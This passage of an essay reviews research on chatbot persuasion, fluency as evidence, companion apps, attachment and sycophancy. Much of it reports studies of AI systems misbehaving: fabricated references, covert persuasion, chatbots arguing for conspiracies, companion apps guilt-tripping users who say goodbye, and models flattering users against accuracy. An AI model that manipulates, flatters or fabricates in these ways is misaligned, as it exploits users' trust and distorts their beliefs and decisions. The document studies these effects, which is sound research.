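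That may go a little too far, because chatbots have brand names, their makers can lose customers, and users can find out that a particular system invents references. Kubsch replies that a chatbot has no reputation at stake in any particular claim, and that an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature, which found that 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated. In another audit, physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

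### What fluency is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should conclude from fluent writing:

odds after reading = odds before × P(fluent | competent) / P(fluent | not competent)

Suppose a reader gives an unknown author a 50 per cent chance of being competent, or odds of 1 to 1. If competent authors are four times as likely as others to write fluently, a fluent page raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Now suppose a chatbot is right half the time on some subject and is equally fluent when it is wrong. Its fluency is then no evidence that an answer is right, so the reader should stay at 50 per cent. A reader who still multiplies the odds by four will be 80 per cent confident in answers that are right half the time.

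The size of the mistake depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 90 per cent of its answers are right, the same habit makes the reader 97 per cent confident, which is off by 7 points instead of 30.

Like a cloned voice, the chatbot's prose misleads without exaggerating the cues people normally trust. Readers respond to it as they would to any good writing, but good writing is now a less reliable sign of accuracy. Readers who notice the errors can unlearn the habit of trusting text because it is well written.

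Noticing errors matters because a reader counts the missed ones as right answers. Suppose the reader's 80 per cent confidence is equivalent to having seen ten answers, eight of them right. The chatbot then gives 20 more answers, ten of them wrong. A reader who catches every error has now seen 18 right answers out of 30, so confidence falls to 60 per cent and will keep falling towards 50 if the chatbot stays wrong half the time. A reader who catches only two of the errors counts 26 right answers out of 30, so confidence rises to 87 per cent.

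### Learning from a bad adviser

People can learn to distrust a confident manner. Kubsch cites work by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted. After that, they preferred a source whose confidence matched its accuracy. Maynard expects clear, repeated feedback about errors to make chatbot users more sceptical too, but leaves how quickly they learn as a question for research. He speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others, because they use chatbots more and feel sure they would spot a problem, but acknowledges that the same experience could equally make them better judges.

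Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether bad experience with a chatbot makes its later advice less persuasive. They told 490 people in Britain that they were helping to test a system called AdviceAI. The system gave half of them useful advice on everyday problems and the other half nonsense. For example, it told one person who asked about teammates not doing their share that daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant would help.

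After three exchanges, AdviceAI gave every participant sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma they had already answered once. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Some participants read advice to keep the promise, and others to sell online.

The bad experience strongly affected impressions. After two answers, participants rated the quality of the useless adviser at −33 and the useful one at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. They still trusted the useless adviser less at the end of the experiment, but its advice on the dilemma was just as persuasive. The two kinds of advice moved answers 24 points apart on a 100-point scale with the useful adviser and 29 points apart with the useless one, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, bad experience could have reduced the effect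 by about a fifth, but not by much more.

Participants in this experiment revised their impression but not their belief. In the trust games, people kept liking an attractive cheat but invested less in those with a bad record. However, three exchanges are not much experience, and participants had no reason to reject the final advice. Someone who judges each answer on its merits would behave the same way, so the result could reflect either careful reading or a failure to learn.

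### Seventy-seven thousand people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far chatbots change political opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain had text conversations with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

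OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more in conversation than with a 200-word text it had written. Maynard cites this study as evidence that AI messages persuade better than human ones, but GPT-4o produced both sides of this comparison.

Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although knowing more about a user should have helped them find a hidden trigger if each person had one. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Larger models persuaded somewhat better, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Changes in later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by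 3.5 points.

The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the sympathetic questioning that canvassers call deep canvassing, did worse than the plain request. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

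More claims also meant more false ones. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model explicitly told to make things up became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

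A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Most of the effect had faded, but enough remained to show that people had not given their original answers just to be polite to the researchers.

### Laypeople, canvassers and debaters

Those figures don't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly compared AI and human persuaders on ten British policy questions. People who had agreed to discuss politics online were randomly matched with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

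| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

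Most of these persuaders could win up to £1,000 for the best performance. No individual among the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. Such large changes after a single conversation about politics fit poorly with Mercier's view that people change their minds too little.

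The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made about 50% more claims than before but were not detectably more persuasive. In normal use, the AI answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

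The slowed AI was presumably just as articulate as the fast version, and people rated it as more humanlike, yet it persuaded them less. If a fluent, humanlike manner were enough to make people believe it, slowing the AI should have made little difference. With the slowed AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7.

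The number of factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked persuasion. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, who made fewer than five claims per conversation by the same kind of count. Speed and length also changed along with the number of claims, and either could affect how much a reader stops to object.

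Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, which suggests that they counted undetected errors as successes.

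The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This does not support Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users, although the experiment measured knowledge of the issue, not general sophistication.

People give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey. In a final experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with the AI, talking with a professional canvasser, or having a conversation about something else, which served as the control. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is closer to reliance because participants gave up money based on what they were told, but the most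 they could lose was a small amount, £1.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Every conversation was in writing between strangers, which put the human persuaders at a disadvantage they would not have in person.

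### Compared with campaign advertisements

Campaigns usually reach voters through advertisements, and an early study found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. The study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), included two experiments with 10,417 people in total. Five weeks after the first experiment, the chatbots and the videos each retained a little over half of their original effect.

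Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that state residents pay. Others argued about the policy with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the control group, the advertisement raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

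On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take two to three minutes to read, and participants also wrote replies. A campaign that can get a voter's attention for only half a minute might still do better with a video. These effects come from a question asked immediately after the conversation, and they count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, so they are not on the same scale as the 9.4 or 13 points in the British experiments.

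In the first of these experiments, telling models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing its average effect over both issues from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Over the two experiments, Chen and colleagues found that such instructions made Anthropic's and xAI's models more persuasive and OpenAI's less. Packing a conversation with facts evidently does not work reliably for every model, even if the most persuasive systems in the British studies worked that way.

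### Whether reasons do the work

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. If chatbots mostly persuade, their success is compatible with vigilance, since Mercier also expects good arguments to change minds. A fixed response to the chatbot's manner would not depend on the reasons it gave.

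In their last experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people advice to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online, and varied the reasons. One group read a recommendation with plausible reasons, for instance that the extra $100 could pay for education. A second group read the recommendation with no reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

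The first two groups together moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between them, so good reasons had no detectable extra effect. People given absurd reasons moved 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation as long as the answer "seems good enough". In this account, readers do check what they read, but only for obvious signs that something is wrong.

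However, even the bare recommendation included a reason. It restated the dilemma, mentioning that the laptop would sell for $300 online and that the uncle had offered $200, and that difference is the main argument for selling it online. Participants could work out for themselves how the extra money would be useful. Reasons may matter more on a question about immigration or taxation, where a chatbot can supply facts that are new to the reader. The researchers also had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and backfire effects have seldom held up elsewhere.

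Conspiracy theories provide a test in which the facts favour one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that were free to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative than did those who heard the case against it, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

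Instructing the chatbots to say only accurate things made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. They could presumably still be as fluent and friendly as before, so their manner alone had not persuaded people. The participants needed to hear something that sounded like evidence. This is somewhat reassuring about how people reason, but it gave the participants little protection because they could not tell that much of the evidence was false. The drop may also be partly because the instruction made the chatbots argue less forcefully.

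### Knowing that the adviser is a machine

In the experiments, labeling a chatbot as AI has mostly made no difference to how persuasive it is, even though the label gives people a chance to discount what it says. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as a human and one that introduced itself as an AI were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later.

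In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants thought a philosopher called Frederick Shields had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (58 versus 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. Both groups' answers to the dilemmas followed the advice equally, so, as with the useless adviser, a worse impression of the source did not reduce belief.

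In one set of studies, people were easier to persuade when they knew they were talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes conversations on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more as a result. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

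Labelling advice as coming from an AI is a poor test of whether people's trust responds to what else they know. The label gives them no reason to think the advice is bad, and many users have good reason to think that AI systems know a great deal. A fairer test would be to tell participants that the system is often wrong on the subject, or that somebody paid for its opinions. The laptop experiment, with its useless adviser, is the closest to such a test, and there too the knowledge had no detectable effect on belief. In Tomaino's explanation, people argued less because of what they believed about AI, which also involves more thought than a reflex would.

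### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes this forecast and accepts that it has come true in studies, but argues that the effect has not appeared in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that AI systems can win a debate, "but they can't make you listen".

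The best evidence for this comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for the policy by about one percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

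Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users argue about politics. But if the policy seldom came up, people may have seen few of the hidden arguments, so the result does not show that they resisted them. A one-point effect is also larger than the average effect of late campaign contact, although opinions on a policy are usually easier to change than votes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of regular users could matter even if each conversation had little effect.

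*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will far exceed human persuaders within our lifetimes and may still not be reliably truthful. It argues that people would then lose much of their justification for beliefs they had formed through argument. The reasoning is similar to that in the fluency example. At present, finding an argument convincing is some evidence that its conclusion is true, because good arguments are easier to make for true conclusions. If a machine could argue equally convincingly for either side, being convinced would no longer be evidence that the conclusion is true. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that there are still limits on what a chatbot can argue convincingly, but only when it has to be accurate.

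The size of any further gain is uncertain. If the trend in the 2025 experiments continued, a hundredfold increase in training computation would add about 3.2 points. The researchers estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points from combining the most effective model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. Better training methods might exceed that, but the researchers also mention theories that there are psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

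Reading time is another limit if the AI's lead over experts comes from how much it writes. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is about half of a typical conversation in the contest with the debaters. The increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with about four extra points. If each tripling adds the same amount, the next four points would need about 110 claims, which would take 22 minutes to read at the same number of words per claim. Few people would read for that long unless they were already interested or being paid.

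Supporters of the animal comparison could point out that 37 claims in one conversation is far more than even elite debaters produce, just as the striped rod is outside the range of real bills. If people treat the sheer number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a chatbot exaggerates that sign. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, but their data fit two others equally well. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. In either case, someone who changes their mind is responding to content. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding clearly irrelevant claims to a case and checking whether persuasion still rises.

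Even if the comparison is right, it does not predict ever stronger persuasion, since gull chicks pecked less once the rod became too thick. The comparison is more useful for suggesting what could weaken the response. A chick soon finds out that a cardboard bill holds no food, but a person who has accepted a false figure about immigration may never learn that it is false unless someone else points it out. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the beliefs the chatbots had created.

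## Companion chatbots and flattery

Most experiments on AI persuasion last for one conversation. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a relationship that can last for months, with the chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. If any AI product affects people the way an oversized egg affects a bird, it should be a companion app.

### More patience than any person has

Mishra, in *Irresistible by Design*, applies the animal comparison to companion chatbots. People want attention, approval and patience, but other people can only give so much of them. Friends get tired, have troubles of their own and sometimes think you are wrong. A companion chatbot is always available and nearly always approving, and it can learn which ways of talking keep a particular user coming back. Mishra thinks that knowing how a chatbot does this offers limited protection.

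Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School makes a similar case in a 2026 working paper, which the HBS AI Institute summarises in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. He draws on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers. People who are attached to someone try to stay close, feel distress when separated, seek that person out for comfort, and draw enough security from the relationship to cope on their own. De Freitas finds evidence of all four among companion users. In one study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection.

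Companions also appear to need care, like a cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest. They act as if they had feelings, so users can come to feel responsible for them. Many companies earn more when users stay longer. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by De Freitas and others in which many companion apps answered a goodbye with emotionally manipulative replies. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Users' activity after the goodbye increased by up to 14 times, but presumably from a low level, since people who say goodbye usually stop typing.

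This is the strongest form of the comparison, but much of the evidence comes from people who chose a companion app and kept using it, which leaves out most of those who disliked it. Researchers have to assign a companion's manner at random to find out how it affects people in general.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with 3,534 British adults. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose inner workings are open to modification, and trained a *steering vector* for it. This is a list of numbers that shifts the model's replies in a chosen direction when the researchers add it to the model's internal activity. Here it made the replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, professed emotion, claims of lived experience and interest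 in the user. If a is the activity at one layer of the model and v is the vector, the altered activity is

a′ = a + λv

The number λ controlled the chatbot's warmth. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, cold and formal at λ = −1, and behaved as usual at λ = 0. Each participant got one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers preferred steering the model this way to giving it a written instruction, because users can talk a chatbot out of an instructed style. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different manner, the steered model hardly changed.

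In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half discussed British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0).

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, in points | Course over the month |
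| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not a detectable difference) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

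Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, so smokers may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of this in their results. As the weeks passed, people enjoyed the warm chatbots less but felt sadder about parting from them and more inclined to seek AI companionship. A gull chick, by contrast, pecks less at a model as it gets used to it.

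The changes were small, however. Participants rated the warm versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session, or about three points less over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from people growing to like the cold versions. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can feel sad about the end of any pleasant routine.

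Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once, for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on average.

The researchers also looked for signs of dependence in individuals, and found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both changes if the two were unrelated, which is more than the study found. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed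 emotional matters and the cold one discussed politics, the figure was one in 11. These changes in ratings don't show that anyone lost sleep or neglected their friends.

### When warmth becomes too much

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

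rating = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³

For liking and attachment, β₁ was positive, while β₂ and β₃ were negative. The slope of the curve is β₁ + 2β₂λ + 3β₃λ². At λ = 0 the slope is β₁, so a little extra warmth raises the rating, but as λ grows the negative terms outweigh β₁ and the rating falls. The trials had no setting between 0.5 and 1, so the position of the peak is known only roughly.

Under the fifth test, a weaker response to the most extreme stimulus counts against a fixed response. But the gulls' rod also worked best at a moderate thickness, so it matters more whether the response peaks at a level beyond anything a person provides. The Kirk trials cannot show this, because none of their participants talked to a human.

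Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared chatbots with people. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot over three weeks or belonged to a control group without one. Some chatbots took the user's side, and others were neutral. On average, participants felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral chatbot than by the people in their lives, but only 0.13 points less understood by the chatbot that took their side. A supernormal stimulus should produce a stronger response than the natural one, but the chatbot that took their side only nearly matched people. Replika users may be different, since they rated their companions above most of the people they knew.

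Participants' sense of being understood fell over the month in Kirk's trial but rose slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim's. This may be because half of Kirk's participants were debating policy, while all of Ibrahim's were describing their own problems.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at λ = 1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The warmest version professed strong feelings and claimed experiences that no machine has had. If people disliked it because they knew those claims were false, then their knowledge weakened the response, which would also count against a fixed response on the third test. They may also have found such intensity tiresome, as they might in a person. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling people that a human wrote the same messages.

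Companies may already be close to the most appealing level. The researchers scored 100 language models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about λ = 0.28, and newer models scored higher than older ones. A company that wanted devoted users would have reason to stay well below the maximum.

### What flattery does to trust

Warmer chatbots tend to agree with users more. On a standard benchmark, raising the steering vector's λ from −1.5 to 1.5 also increased the model's rate of *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) from 37 to 89 per cent.

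Researchers have known for some time why chatbots flatter. By 2024 Sharma and colleagues had shown that the human preference data used in training can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More recent studies examine how flattery affects users.

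Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People who used a flattering chatbot later rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used an unflattering one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, reported 8 per cent more trust in its competence, and were more inclined to use it again.

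The experiment exaggerates the effect of flattery because it compared the flattering chatbot with one that researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the flattering chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, though more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Flattery may mainly spare people the doubts a critic would have raised, which can still do harm if they would otherwise have asked a candid friend.

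In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether more flattery earns more approval. They instructed three versions of a chatbot to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and gave a fourth no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales. The table combines their ratings with results from automated tests of the same chatbots.

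| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure from a user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

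People preferred the other three versions to the objective one, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Making the chatbot more flattering than usual did not detectably increase people's preference for it. On the fifth test, the response to flattery levels off, and today's chatbots seem to have reached that level without being told to flatter.

The objective version's tone may have counted against it as much as its disagreement did, and Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately. Participants never saw the accuracy scores, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. All four versions changed opinions about equally often, but the objective one left people less confident in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary version.

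### Spotting a flatterer

People often fail to notice flattery by a chatbot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 students repaired faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one that supported their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and often followed its unhelpful advice, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference in how much the chatbots agreed with them. The sample was small, and the students, as beginners, were poorly placed to recognise bad advice.

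People become warier when flattery is obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either changed its position to match theirs or kept a balanced view, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. Matching the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral, but reduced it when the chatbot also praised them. Sun and Wang suggest that several pleasing signals together look like a strategy. This suspicion is a form of epistemic vigilance, which a chatbot avoids triggering when it agrees without praise.

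People can also lose trust in a chatbot that agrees with factual mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those who used a chatbot that endorsed false statements relied on it only 58 per cent of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. Personal advice is harder to check than facts, because people can't look up whether, for example, they were right to leave a party early.

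Other users know about the flattery and like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in 9.5 per cent of them and positive feelings in 10 per cent. Some people valued the support for their mental health. Only 1.3 per cent reported a loss of trust, typically because the chatbot praised everything and so its feedback became meaningless. Cheng and colleagues expect that making sycophancy visible would change people's preferences, but they did not test this.

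### Whether attachment brings belief

You can be fond of a friend and still ignore his advice about money. Similarly, being attached to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean believing what it says, and there is little direct evidence on whether attachment makes people accept more of its claims.

Some of the evidence comes from interviews. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a user whose companion chatbot said that backing away when things get difficult was "actually a very smart thing to do". The user accepted this, trusted the chatbot more and consulted it more often. The account is plausible, but it shows that trust followed approval, not whether affection played any part.

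When a chatbot raised money for charity in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people gave about €1 more for each extra point of closeness they felt to the chatbot. That is a correlation, and generous people may simply feel closer to whoever is asking. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites a general-knowledge task in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that respect for a chatbot's intellect matters more than a sense of kinship with it.

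The most relevant experiment tested warmth rather than attachment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that needed flood barriers and asked whether they approved a budget recommended by experts. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. For some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis. On its own, this friendliness made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on the final decision. Most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, whether or not the assistant was friendly. A few friendly phrases in one conversation are a poor substitute for months of companionship, but they should have made the assistant more persuasive if a warm manner triggered belief.

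In the Kirk trials, the warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, so participants who came to think that AI is conscious were, in a sense, accepting their companion's word. After a month, people with a warm version rated AI 11 points higher on *seeming* conscious than people with a cold version did, but only 5 points higher on actually *being* conscious, and most still thought it was not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, which people can do without believing the face is real.

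That belief also kept rising with λ, whereas attachment peaked at 0.5, which suggests that attachment was not the main cause of the change in beliefs about consciousness. A better answer may come from other parts of the same trial, in which participants discussed a moral dilemma and a possible donation to charity with their chatbot each week. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately.

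There is somewhat more evidence that warmth and flattery affect reliance. The warm versions of the chatbot scored 2.7 points higher than the cold ones on a measure that combined acting on the chatbot's advice or information with wanting to consult it between sessions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who used the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people who used the neutral one. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin. The smaller margin was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful and pleasant, but not to feeling more certain. This is consistent with people returning to a chatbot for comfort and incidentally taking its advice.

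### Company for people who are lonely

People differ in how much they want approval from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The flattering chatbot was the one that 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the 33 per cent expected if all three were equally popular. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. The remaining 45 per cent preferred one of the other two, and those who picked the challenging chatbot often valued its objectivity. Sticklebacks defending a territory do not vary in this way in their response to red bellies.

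Researchers have had trouble predicting who will be affected. In the longer study, flattery had similar effects on people with weak and strong social ties, and on people with more and less prior trust in AI advice. But the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) reports that the risks of companions seem concentrated in heavy users, often isolated ones, some of whom have had withdrawal-like symptoms when a service closed. Both findings could be right, because trials with ordinary adults can detect small average changes but would miss rare cases of serious dependence. Mishra also accepts that users vary and that some will benefit.

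Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that most people who get emotional support from AI don't fit the picture of a lonely person with a companion app. A third of the participants in the main Kirk trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email may end up talking about the problems in their marriage that led to it.

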